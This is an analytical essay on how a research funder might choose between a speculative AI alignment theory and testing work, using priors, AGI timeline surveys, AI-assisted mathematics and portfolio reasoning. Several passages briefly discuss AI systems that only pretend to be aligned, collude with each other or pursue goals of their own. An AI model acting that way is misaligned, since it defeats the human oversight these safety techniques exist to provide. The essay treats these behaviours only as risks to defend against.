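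*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen 2013) proposed a Pareto distribution for forecasting progress toward AGI, and partly justified it with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record so far. Applied to research, the rule treats each researcher-year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 100 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 trials is 1 − 101/201, almost exactly 50 percent. Using a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1 therefore amounts to applying Laplace's rule.

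Davidson points out that the rule has a serious problem because it gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success. In C's case, the first researcher to try would have had an even chance of completing the theory within a year, which surely nobody believed. Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson replaces the 50 percent chance for the first trial with a much lower one, preferably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per calendar year, and gets a central estimate of about 8 percent. Other plausible inputs give 1 to 18 percent.

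Davidson chose this range for AGI and for calendar years, but it shows how much C's chance of success depends on the chance assigned to the first researcher-year. If that chance was 1 in 100, the next 100 researcher-years together have a 33 percent chance of success. If it was 1 in 300, they have a 20 percent chance, and if it was 1 in 1,000, they have an 8 percent chance. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. Davidson also concludes that a very low forecast would mostly reflect how hard someone expected the task to be before it began, and both conclusions apply to C as well.

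The table shows the chance that the next 100 researcher-years succeed under four priors. The last column assumes that success first became possible at 30 researcher-years.

| Prior for C's difficulty | If C is certainly soluble | With a 30% prior chance that it is insoluble |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, up to 3,000 researcher-years | 20% | 13% |
| Log-uniform, up to 30,000 | 12% | 8% |
| Pareto, shape 0.5 | 29% | 16% |
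| Pareto, shape 1 | 50% | 21% |

The 20 percent break-even falls within the range of estimates in both columns, so the choice of prior decides whether the funder backs C. But the range is much narrower in the last column, because C's lack of success so far lowers the optimistic estimates most. With a shape of 1, about 70 percent of soluble agendas would already have succeeded, so C's failure raises the chance that it is insoluble to 59 percent. Anyone who takes insolubility seriously will therefore find it hard to put C's chance of success far above 20 percent, and testing is the better choice under three of the four priors.

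Historical data might help a funder choose among these priors. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and resolved. The time to a proof fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, which means that an open conjecture had about a 0.7 percent chance of being proved each year, however long it had been open. The data are consistent with Cotton-Barratt's model, which implies a constant yearly chance if total effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, but other models would fit the data too.

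The half-life itself is weak evidence about C. A conjecture proved within a year seldom becomes famous, so a list of famous conjectures probably makes mathematics look slower than it is. The list also contains only precisely stated problems, and C doesn't have a precise statement yet.

### How much time is left

C's chance also depends on how long people can keep working. Suppose they spend 50 researcher-years on it each year.

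| Deadline | Total effort by then | Chance if y is 3,000 | Chance if y is 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 200 researcher-years | 20% | 12% |
| 5 years | 350 | 37% | 22% |
| 10 years | 600 | 53% | 31% |

Nobody knows which deadline applies. In February 2026, 59 attendees of an upcoming summit on existential risk, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety, named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI. They defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight of them also named a year for a 25 percent chance, and the median was 2030.

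These two medians are enough for a crude distribution. The funder can put a 25 percent chance on AGI before 2030, 25 percent on 2030 to 2033, and 50 percent on later dates, and let deadlines of two, five and ten years stand for the three periods. If y is 3,000, C's chance is

0.25 × 20% + 0.25 × 37% + 0.5 × 53% = 41%.

Using the average deadline of 6.75 years instead would give 43 percent, which is slightly too high because each extra year adds less to C's chance than the year before. If y is 30,000, the weighted figure is 24 percent.

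The spread of the 59 answers is a poor measure of the funder's uncertainty. Each answer is the midpoint of one person's beliefs, and people who agree on 2033 may each think 2028 and 2050 are quite possible. The group is also self-selected, since someone who expects AGI to take a century has less reason to attend such a summit.

The arrival of AGI by this definition also only approximates the deadline. Some respondents gave later dates because the definition covers manual jobs, which require robots, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. Engineers would also need time to apply the theory. If C has to succeed two years before AGI arrives, its chance of success drops from 41 to 30 percent if y is 3,000, and from 24 to 18 percent if y is 30,000.

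A funder who prefers a Pareto prior because it makes C look promising should consider using one for the deadline too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper*, a notice about Fallenstein and Mennen's work, quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution favors short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median. An early deadline would leave C less time.

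### Whose money pays for the later years

The chances of success within five and ten years are higher only because more people will have done more work by then. At this pace, the funder's $10 million runs out after two years. Funding the work for five years would take $15 million more than the funder has, and funding it for ten years would take $40 million more.

If nobody else will pay, C's chance is 20.4 percent even if the deadline is decades away, and an early deadline can only reduce it. A 5 percent risk of having just one year left would bring it below 20 percent.

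If other funders will pay for 50 researcher-years a year in any case, the grant adds 100 researcher-years to theirs, and the funder should count only the difference this makes. With y at 3,000:

| Deadline | Chance without the grant | Chance with it | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 32% | 6.0 units |
| 5 years | 37% | 44% | 3.7 units |
| 10 years | 53% | 57% | 2.3 units |

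All three values are below the 10 units that testing returns. A later deadline makes C more likely to succeed and the funder's contribution less important.

In his version of this calculation, Cotton-Barratt assumes that other people's spending does not respond to the funder's, but he accepts that this could be wrong in either direction. A grant might attract money by showing that the area is worthwhile, or other funders might leave because the best opportunities are gone. Suppose the $10 million persuades others to put in the remaining $40 million, and that C would otherwise get nothing. The grant then accounts for the whole 53 percent chance, worth 26 units. But if the others would have spent their $40 million on testing at the same rate of return, the combined $50 million would have bought 50 units. Persuading them would be worthwhile only if they would otherwise have spent their money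 much less usefully.

### Leaving unfinished work to AI systems

In these calculations, C gets no credit for an unfinished theory. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that this is a mistake if AI systems will soon do research. People will have to direct those systems, and can direct them only toward ideas that somebody has already made clear enough to describe. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could serve as a prompt for a future AI researcher. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. On this view, it can be reasonable to prioritize work that humans alone would need decades to make practical, even if AGI is near.

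The argument in effect moves the deadline from the automation of AI research to the later point at which even work by AI systems would come too late.

To include this in the estimate, let q be the increase in the chance that AI systems complete the theory in time because C's team left them something to build on. The expected value of C becomes

50 × [p + (1 − p) × q].

If p is 12 percent, C beats testing once q passes about 9 percentage points.

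Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, points out that someone must decide to have AI systems pursue the agenda. If the leaders of AI companies do not respect it, they are unlikely to assign AI systems to it, and the human work will probably be wasted. Jurkovic concludes that researchers should try to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, and should leave engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy.

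This condition could easily determine whether to pursue C. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone directs AI systems to the theory, and that C's notes would then raise the chance of a timely solution by 20 percentage points. Then q is 10 points and C is worth 10.5 units. If the chance that someone directs AI systems to the theory is only 25 percent, q is 5 points and C is worth 8.3 units.

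Wentworth disagrees with Jurkovic about who decides. He says no company has kept a large lead for long, so researchers outside the companies will be able to use nearly the best models on whatever agenda they like, but they need the skill to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira answers that the companies control most of the computing power and would use more of it for their own research once AI could automate that research. Thane Ruthenis adds that the companies might stop selling access to their best models, for instance if the models became too useful for cyberattacks, and that a 90-day lag could matter a great deal if progress accelerates.

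Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results from an internal model that outsiders could not use, though it said it was working toward a release. An outside team that wanted to finish C with the strongest mathematical model would have had to wait for that release.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepts that half-finished work is better than nothing but thinks that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Time spent on deep theory also can't be spent on policy or the safety of existing systems. If the theory is misguided, passing it to AI researchers could entrench a bad idea. He also suspects motivated reasoning, because the argument justifies work that theorists already want to do.

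The factor of ten is a guess, but it would decide the comparison here. Even if C were certain to succeed given enough time, it would be worth a tenth of 50, or 5 units, which is half of what testing returns. Supporters who justify C mainly by its value to future AI researchers would have to defend a much smaller discount.

Other commenters doubt that anyone could rely on the AIs that would take over the work. An AI able to complete a theory of generalization might have goals of its own, so people would need some way to check its work. One commenter concludes that researchers with little time should develop ways to verify an approach before they hand it over. C's team could start by writing down what would count as an adequate theory, which would also help human successors.

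### When AI changes what a researcher-year buys

The model adds 100 future researcher-years to 100 past ones as if they were equivalent. In 2026, AI made that assumption doubtful for mathematics, C's main tool.

In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, but had found a related result. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check proofs. Volunteers certified the proof as correct the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*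 (2026).

In August, a forecaster using AI Impacts' half-life would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 1 in 600 chance of being resolved within three months. A Pareto prior with a shape of 1, applied to the 167 years since 1859, gives nearly the same figure. One such surprise proves little, because people notice when a famous problem is resolved and overlook the problems that remain open.

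OpenAI's October release is better evidence, because the number of attempts is known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. It fully solved about 234 of those (63 percent), or 6 percent of all the problems it tried. At the historical rate for famous conjectures, solving 6 percent would take about nine years. The comparison is rough because the two lists contain different kinds of problems, but a base rate from before 2026 is a poor guide to problems of this type.

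The results took very little effort. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. That would pay a researcher earning $100,000 a year for about one to nine weeks, though these figures leave out the cost of developing the model.

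*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude on the Riemann proof. No single rate for converting AI effort into researcher-years would fit both cases.

C's chance depends heavily on the exchange rate. If AI made each researcher ten times as productive, the next 100 researcher-years would accomplish as much as 1,000 did before, and with y at 3,000, C's chance would be 71 percent instead of 20. If AI sped up only half of the work tenfold, the 100 researcher-years would accomplish as much as 182 did before, and the chance would be about 30 percent. Even if that half took no researcher time at all, the chance would rise only to 32 percent.

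C is probably closer to the case where AI speeds up only part of the work. Certifying the Riemann proof required a precise statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already written and vetted. C's researchers have no such statement. AI systems may help them write one, but the systems' success at proving well-defined conjectures is weak evidence of that.

AI that makes mathematicians faster is likely to make AI developers faster too, so a large speed-up would probably also shorten the deadline. The funder should not combine a tenfold speed-up with a ten-year deadline unless it has a reason to expect both. An early deadline could still raise C's chance of success if the speed-up is large enough. Two years of work at ten times the old pace has a 71 percent chance of success, compared with 53 percent for ten years at the old pace. If AI speeds up only half of the work, the two-year chance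 is 30 percent. The funder can ask C's team how much of the grant would go toward deciding what the theory must explain and how much toward proving stated conjectures, and apply a large speed-up only to the proofs.

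## Dividing money among agendas

C needs a 20 percent chance of success to beat testing, and some reasonable priors put its chance above that and others below. So far the funder has had to give C either the whole $10 million or nothing. If C's team can also use a smaller sum, the funder could support both C and testing. Some reasons for splitting money under uncertainty are much better than others.

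### Why spread the money at all

One reason to divide money among agendas is diminishing returns. The first million dollars for an agenda pays for its best people and most promising ideas, and later millions pay for weaker ones. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) explains how Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, applied this idea to global health. It tried to fund the best area until an extra dollar there did no more good than an extra dollar elsewhere. In Oehlsen's example, a funder who wants to save children's lives compares malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa with childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in that region in 2019, and a year's preventive treatment costs about $5 to $6.50 per child, so malaria comes first. Cancer would get money only after the cheap ways of preventing malaria ran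 out, and no existing foundation is large enough to reach that point.

Diminishing returns therefore justify splitting money only if the funder can give the best option so much that additional money would do more good elsewhere. *Returns functions and funding gaps* makes the same point about charities: even if organization A starts out more effective than B, a donor should switch to B once further gifts to A would do less good than gifts to B.

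People also spread money because they want at least one success. Suppose a rival team could produce an equally good theory of generalization by another route, and a second theory would add nothing to the first. If $10 million gives either team a 20 percent chance of success and $20 million gives one team a 40 percent chance, the funder should give all $20 million to one team, because splitting it gives only a 36 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8²). Under the log-uniform model, splitting is better. With an upper limit of 3,000 researcher-years, giving $20 million to one team yields a 32 percent chance of success, while giving $10 million to each team yields a 37 percent chance of at least one success. Splitting is better here because returns diminish, so wanting at least one success is not a separate reason to divide the money. It matters more for deciding which agendas to combine.

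Risk aversion is the third reason. A cautious funder might prefer 10 certain units from testing to a 25 percent chance of 50 units from C, which is worth 12.5 on average. A funder who only maximizes expected value would choose C, but should still subtract any losses that C's failure would cause. If failure would discourage the donor from making later grants worth 3 units, C is worth 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 3 = 10.25 units. Once that loss is counted, this funder needs no further allowance for risk.

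### Shares under logarithmic returns

In the log-uniform model, each doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success, and this leads to a simple rule for dividing money. Let V be the value of success, z₀ the effort that everyone has put into an agenda so far, and z the total after further work. Let L be the log-width of the remaining range of difficulty, ln(y/z₀), where y is the highest plausible difficulty. The expected value of the further work is

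V × ln(z/z₀) / L,

and one more researcher-year adds about V / (L × z).

At the best split, an extra researcher-year adds the same value to every agenda that receives money. Otherwise, the funder could gain by moving money between agendas. The added value is V / (L × z), so cumulative effort, z, should be proportional to V / L, the agenda's value divided by its log-width. If an agenda might be insoluble, the funder should first multiply V by the probability that it can succeed.

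Cotton-Barratt reaches a matching result for a sole funder who can spend money on a problem now or invest it for a year. The funder's total spending to date should be kB/i, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, i is the interest rate, and k is the chance of eventual success divided by the log-width. With 3 percent interest and k at 1/15, the total should be about twice B. Because the interest rate is the same for all problems, the best totals for two problems are proportional to their values of kB. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt conjectures that someone who knows the benefits of solving several problems but not their difficulties should work on them in parallel, with resources proportional to the benefits.

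To see how this limits the harm of a crude estimate, suppose a large funder has $40 million, enough for 400 researcher-years, to divide between C and the rival theory. To keep the formula simple, assume now that the two theories answer different questions, so if both succeed, both count in full. Each theory has had 100 researcher-years of work and has an upper limit of 3,000. The rival is worth 50 units.

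| Estimated value of C | Best total effort on C and the rival | New researcher-years for each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 300 and 300 | 200 and 200 |
| 100 units | 400 and 200 | 300 and 100 |
| 200 units | 480 and 120 | 380 and 20 |

Doubling C's estimated value doubles C's total funding relative to the rival's, but the rival still gets money. If C is worth 50 units and the funder mistakenly uses 100, the expected value of the $40 million falls from 32.3 units to 30.6, a loss of about 5 percent, compared with 27 percent if the funder gave everything to C.

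A tenfold mistake about difficulty has a limited effect here too. If C's upper limit is 30,000 researcher-years instead of 3,000, its best total falls by 40 percent relative to the rival's.

This protection is much weaker for a small grant, because the rule divides cumulative effort, not the new money. With $10 million, the funder can pay for only 100 researcher-years. If the two theories are equally valuable, each gets 50. If C is worth twice as much, the best totals are 200 for C and 100 for its rival. The rival already has 100, so C gets the entire grant.

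The protection also depends on diminishing returns on both sides, but in the running example testing yields a constant one unit per $1 million. Work on C yields about 1.5 units per $1 million at first, falling to one unit after 47 researcher-years. The funder should therefore give C $4.7 million and testing $5.3 million, for an expected total of 11.0 units. Testing alone would yield 10 units and C alone 10.2. But C should get nothing if its upper limit is 30,000, and everything if its success is worth 100 units. The shares would be less sensitive to these estimates if the example realistically allowed for the declining value of testing.

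### How quickly returns diminish

Cotton-Barratt also argues that whole fields tend to have logarithmic returns. Suppose a field's problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each order, and harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the problems at each order of magnitude cost about ten times as much to solve as those at the previous one and yield about the same benefit.

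A spreadsheet example shows how close returns are to logarithmic when researchers work at once on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Logarithmic returns would make extra effort worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units of work as after 200, and in the example it is worth about a quarter as much. Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to be worse near the beginning or end of a field, and does not expect smooth returns where one discovery is far more valuable than the next. Conceptual alignment research may meet both conditions. The log-uniform model still applies to a single agenda, but it describes the funder's expectations, and the agenda could produce nothing for years and then a theory.

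Returns may also diminish more slowly than logarithmically. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the cost-effectiveness of funding opportunities follows a power law and funders take the best ones first, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to total spending raised to the power −η. Logarithmic returns correspond to an η of 1, and the post cites Open Philanthropy's estimate that η is 0.375 for GiveWell.

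A lower η makes shares more sensitive to estimates, because an agenda's best total is proportional to its weight (V / L in the logarithmic case) raised to the power 1/η. If two agendas deserve equal totals and the funder then doubles its estimate for one, the split becomes 67 to 33 with an η of 1, and 86 to 14 with an η of 0.375. In a reply to the post, Cotton-Barratt still favors the log-uniform model for the difficulty of research breakthroughs, but thinks a power law might suit opportunities to fund research, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to pay for. GiveWell's figure is weak evidence about C because it comes from charities that mostly expand proven programs, but it is an example of a large funder using a value far from 1.

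### Agendas that fail together

A portfolio can seem safer than it is because it contains several agendas. Suppose a funder supports five agendas, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

Now suppose all five agendas depend on one assumption, for example that researchers can break a network's internal activity into parts they understand. The assumption has a 25 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has an independent 40 percent chance of success, and if it is false, all five fail. Each agenda still has a 10 percent chance (0.25 × 0.4), but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.25 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 23 percent.

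| Number of agendas | Chance of at least one success if independent | With the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 25% |

Correlation between agendas matters if one success changes the value of another. The expected number of successes among the five agendas is 0.5 whether their outcomes are independent or correlated. A funder who values every success at 50 units therefore expects 25 units either way and should ignore the correlation. If one success makes the others redundant, the independent set is worth about 20 units and the correlated set about 12.

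A funder who needs only one success should therefore accept a much lower chance of success from an agenda that is independent of the others. Adding a fifth correlated agenda to the first four raises the chance of at least one success by 1.3 percentage points. An unrelated agenda with only a 1.7 percent chance of succeeding would raise it by the same amount.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI safety techniques. Many safety researchers now favor defense in depth, which means using several protections so that some can fail without causing a disaster. If ten protections each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less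 reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

One paper compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or models that only pretend to be aligned. Three common techniques had almost the same weaknesses: training a model on people's ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on a weaker supervisor's judgments. Five of the seven conditions threatened all three, and collusion between AI systems also threatened the last two.

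Two other techniques complemented each other much better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly threatened both was a model generalizing dangerously from its alignment training.

Dung and Mai based these ratings on argument, not experiments, and call them highly uncertain. In their table, they rate iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in their discussion they warn that it may be prone to both. They studied how finished techniques could fail in use, not how research agendas could fail to produce a technique. A funder has to consider correlations within both kinds of failure.

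The comparison offers an argument for Agenda C. Dangerous generalization threatened six of the seven techniques. If C's theory helped people predict or prevent that failure, it could make several other techniques more reliable. That would be a reason to value C's success at more than 50 units, but it would not make success more likely.

### Equal division as a benchmark

A funder with little confidence in its estimates can divide the money equally among agendas, as investors have long done among assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 models for choosing a portfolio on seven sets of market data. None consistently did better than putting an equal share into every asset.

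The measures included the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset by how much the return varies. According to a 2006 draft of *1/N*, a standard optimized portfolio of American stock sectors had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when the researchers chose its weights with hindsight, compared with 0.19 for equal division. When they chose the weights from earlier data alone, as a real investor must, the optimized portfolio's ratio fell to 0.08.

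An optimizer can turn a small estimation error into an enormous bet. In the draft's example, two assets have the same average return of 8 percent, the same risk, and a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio puts half the money in each. If someone mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the standard method puts 635 percent of the investor's wealth in the first asset and −535 percent in the second, which means selling borrowed shares of the second to buy more of the first.

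More data would eventually fix this, but DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need around 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data, according to the draft. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024), a replication, found that equal division is still hard to beat.

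Funders have even less data than investors, so the warning about poor estimates applies to them at least as strongly. The extreme weights do not carry over, because funders cannot give an agenda a negative grant. The performance measures also reward low risk, which does not matter to a funder who maximizes expected value.

Equal division might also do worse in research than in markets. Investors bid up the price of a good asset until it is less of a bargain, but no similar market evens out the value of research agendas. In simulations, DeMiguel and colleagues found that optimizing is more likely to beat equal division when there are few assets, a long history, and a large true advantage to the optimal allocation. A funder comparing five very unequal agendas may have few options and a large advantage to gain, but never a long history.

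If returns were constant, dividing $10 million equally among the ten conceptual agendas would be worth 9 units, no more than a random pick. Following estimates with a correlation of only 0.3 would be worth 11.8. Diminishing returns would narrow or reverse that gap. DeMiguel and colleagues propose equal division as a benchmark that anything more complicated has to beat, though they do not recommend it as a strategy. A funder can use it the same way, by asking for a reason before giving one agenda more than another.

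In the draft, the model with the best Sharpe ratios ignored estimates of average returns, used only estimates of how assets vary together, and did not allow negative holdings. Even so, it was not reliably better than equal division. A funder may likewise find it easier to judge which agendas rely on the same assumption than how likely any of them is to succeed.

### How AI companies and large funders divide their money

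Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early example of an AI company describing its safety research as a portfolio. The company considered three possibilities, which were that existing techniques were already nearly sufficient, that alignment would take a large scientific effort, and that alignment was essentially impossible. It aimed mainly at the middle case, where it expected safety research to make the most difference. If alignment was impossible, the same research might produce the evidence needed to persuade the world to stop. Diversifying across assumptions about the problem in this way protects better against correlated failure than merely having many projects.

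Other organizations have since used similar language. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles, and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing how to prevent AI misuse. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, on the grounds that no single organization can ensure AGI is safe. In the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI adds that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions.

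The Alignment Project spreads its money widely. The UK AI Security Institute puts the fund at over £27 million and lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among its backers. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK Government's *The Alignment Project*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The teams could still share an assumption if they all learned it from the same papers.

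Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, makes some much more concentrated bets. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It gave $160 million to a single new alignment organization, Resolution, which is more than four times the whole Alignment Project fund. It also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three.

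Coefficient Giving hedges mainly over when AI will transform the world. One team plans for the possibility that this happens within a few years, while others specialize by subject and spread their work across different timelines. The foundation also turns down good proposals to keep money for its most important bets. These accounts describe how organizations want to allocate money and provide little evidence that the resulting portfolios are good. But they do show that experienced funders with access to similar information can differ greatly in how much they concentrate their money.

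### A small funder and the rest of the field

The funder in the running example, with $10 million, should not copy any of these portfolios. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest, lists expected giving in 2026 that adds up to about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, though its figures are rough and partly overlap. The funder's $10 million is less than 1 percent of that total.

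The proportional rule applies to the field's cumulative effort, so a small funder should look for the agenda that is furthest below its best total. Suppose the field has spent $1 billion on three agendas (all figures invented), and define one unit as what another $1 million would achieve if spent on studying how models reason.

| Agenda | Spent so far | Best total | Units from another $1 million |
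|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $600 million | $500 million | 0.8 |
| How models reason | $300 million | $300 million | 1.0 |
| Theory of generalization | $100 million | $200 million | 2.0 |

A funder who divided $10 million in the same proportions as past spending would get about 10 units. Dividing it in the proportions of the best totals would yield about 11, and giving it all to the theory would yield about 19. Even then, most of the gap would remain, so the small funder has no reason to diversify, although the field as a whole does.

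*Regranting in 2026*, a post in favor of giving money to part-time grantmakers, makes a similar argument about people. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, partly because everyone's knowledge and contacts are limited and outsiders notice different opportunities. This is plausible, but an agenda may also look neglected because better-informed funders considered it and rejected it. The small funder should ask them why they didn't fund it before assuming that they overlooked it. It should also check whether another funder is about to fund it.

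### Minimum scale

Spreading money can also leave every agenda with too little. The split of $4.7 million for C and $5.3 million for testing was based on the assumption that each researcher-year adds something to C's chance of success. But if confirming any theory would take 80 researcher-years of routine experiments, C's share would pay for only 47 of them. Unless someone else added money, C would have no chance of a payoff, and the funder would do better to give testing the full $10 million.

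The size of a fund's grants therefore limits which agendas it can support. At $100,000 per researcher-year, £1 million pays for about 13 researcher-years, enough for a well-defined piece of C but not for all of it. Dividing money equally among many agendas is worse. The IAPS survey listed 105 research areas, and splitting $10 million equally among them would give each about $95,000, less than one researcher-year costs.

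A funder can check for this problem by asking each team for the smallest grant that would give it a realistic chance of a useful result, and what the team would do with half that amount. If several agendas have high minimums, the funder may have to back one and leave the others to someone else, even if their estimated payoffs are nearly equal.

### Equal shares still contain estimates

Equal division still depends on judgment, because the shares depend on how someone drew up the list of agendas. If the funder divides $10 million equally among five agendas, C gets $2 million. If C's team splits the same research into two agendas, one on the statistics of generalization and one on its geometry, there are six agendas and the two halves together get $3.3 million. A split proportional to value avoids this problem if the funder also divides C's value between the halves, but the funder then needs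 an estimate of C's value.

Any division of money among agendas, even an equal one, implies an estimate of their relative worth. Under logarithmic returns, a funder who would give C twice the total effort of another agenda with the same log-width must think success at C is worth twice as much, after allowing for the chance that either is insoluble. Giving both the same total implies that success at each is worth the same. As with the break-even probability, the funder can work backward from a proposed division to the assumptions behind it and decide whether to defend them.

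Shrinking the estimates toward the average first usually brings the shares much closer together. Suppose two conceptual agendas have received the same effort so far, and the funder estimates that a $10 million grant would be worth 40 units in one and 9 in the other. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the first agenda should have 4.4 times the total effort of the second. But if the estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with true values and such agendas average 9 units, the 40 shrinks to 11.8 and the 9 does not change. The first agenda should then have only about 1.3 times the total effort. At a correlation of zero, the 40 shrinks to 9 as well, and both agendas should have the same total effort.

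## Funding in stages and paying for information

A funder that commits all its money at once has to rely on its first estimates. It could instead give C's team a small grant, see what the work produces, and then decide about the rest. Suppose the funder settles on a 15 percent chance that C succeeds after looking at the reasonable priors. C is then worth 7.5 units and testing (Agenda A) is worth 10, so funding C in full instead of A loses 2.5 units. A small first grant to C may still be a good use of money.

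### Option value and the value of information

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open in a debate about nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of a natural area. The development is irreversible, and people may later learn that the untouched land was worth more than they thought, so waiting can be right even when the development has a positive expected return. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for this extra value of waiting: the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

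Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made a similar argument about companies deciding when to build a factory. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) discusses how the two ideas are related. For a research funder, option value is the worth of being able to stop, expand or switch later. Grants are irreversible in that the funder can't move money to testing once C's team has spent it.

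The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the calculation in 1966. It averages the value of the best choice after each possible answer, then subtracts the value of choosing now. If no answer would change the choice, the information is worth nothing.

If the funder knew for certain whether C would succeed, it would switch from testing to C in 15 percent of cases and gain 40 units each time. That knowledge is therefore worth 0.15 × 40 = 6 units on average, and no study of C's chances can be worth more.

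The two values depend on each other. A funder who has already spent the money can't act on good news about C, and holding money back doesn't help if nothing new will come to light. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that the two are still different quantities.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. This assumption fits wilderness better than research, where the funder usually has to pay for some of the work to learn anything. If nobody works on a theory of generalization, for example, a year of waiting will teach the funder little about whether the theory is possible.

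### A pilot for Agenda C

Suppose the funder can find another $1 million for a pilot, which would otherwise buy one unit of testing. The pilot gives a promising result in 80 percent of the cases where C would succeed and in 20 percent of the cases where it would not. In 1,000 hypothetical agendas like C:

1. 150 would succeed, and the pilot gives a promising result for 120 of them.
2. 850 would fail, and the pilot gives a promising result for 170 of them.
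3. Of the 290 with promising results, 120 would succeed, or 41 percent. C is then worth 20.7 units, so the funder should back it.
4. Of the other 710, only 30 would succeed, or 4 percent. C is then worth 2.1 units, so the funder should pay for testing.

The pilot has a 29 percent chance of a promising result, which would make C 10.7 units better than testing. The expected gain is 0.29 × 10.7 = 3.1 units, or 2.1 after subtracting the cost of the pilot. With the same estimate of its chances, C is therefore worth exploring through a pilot even though funding it in full from the start was a bad bet.

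The gain is slightly larger if the pilot is part of the work itself. If C needs $10 million in total and the pilot uses the first $1 million, the funder wastes that $1 million only if it stops after the pilot, and the net gain is 2.4 units.

Even after a promising result, C is more likely to fail than to succeed. A funder that follows this plan correctly will still see most of its full grants fail, and should warn its board beforehand.

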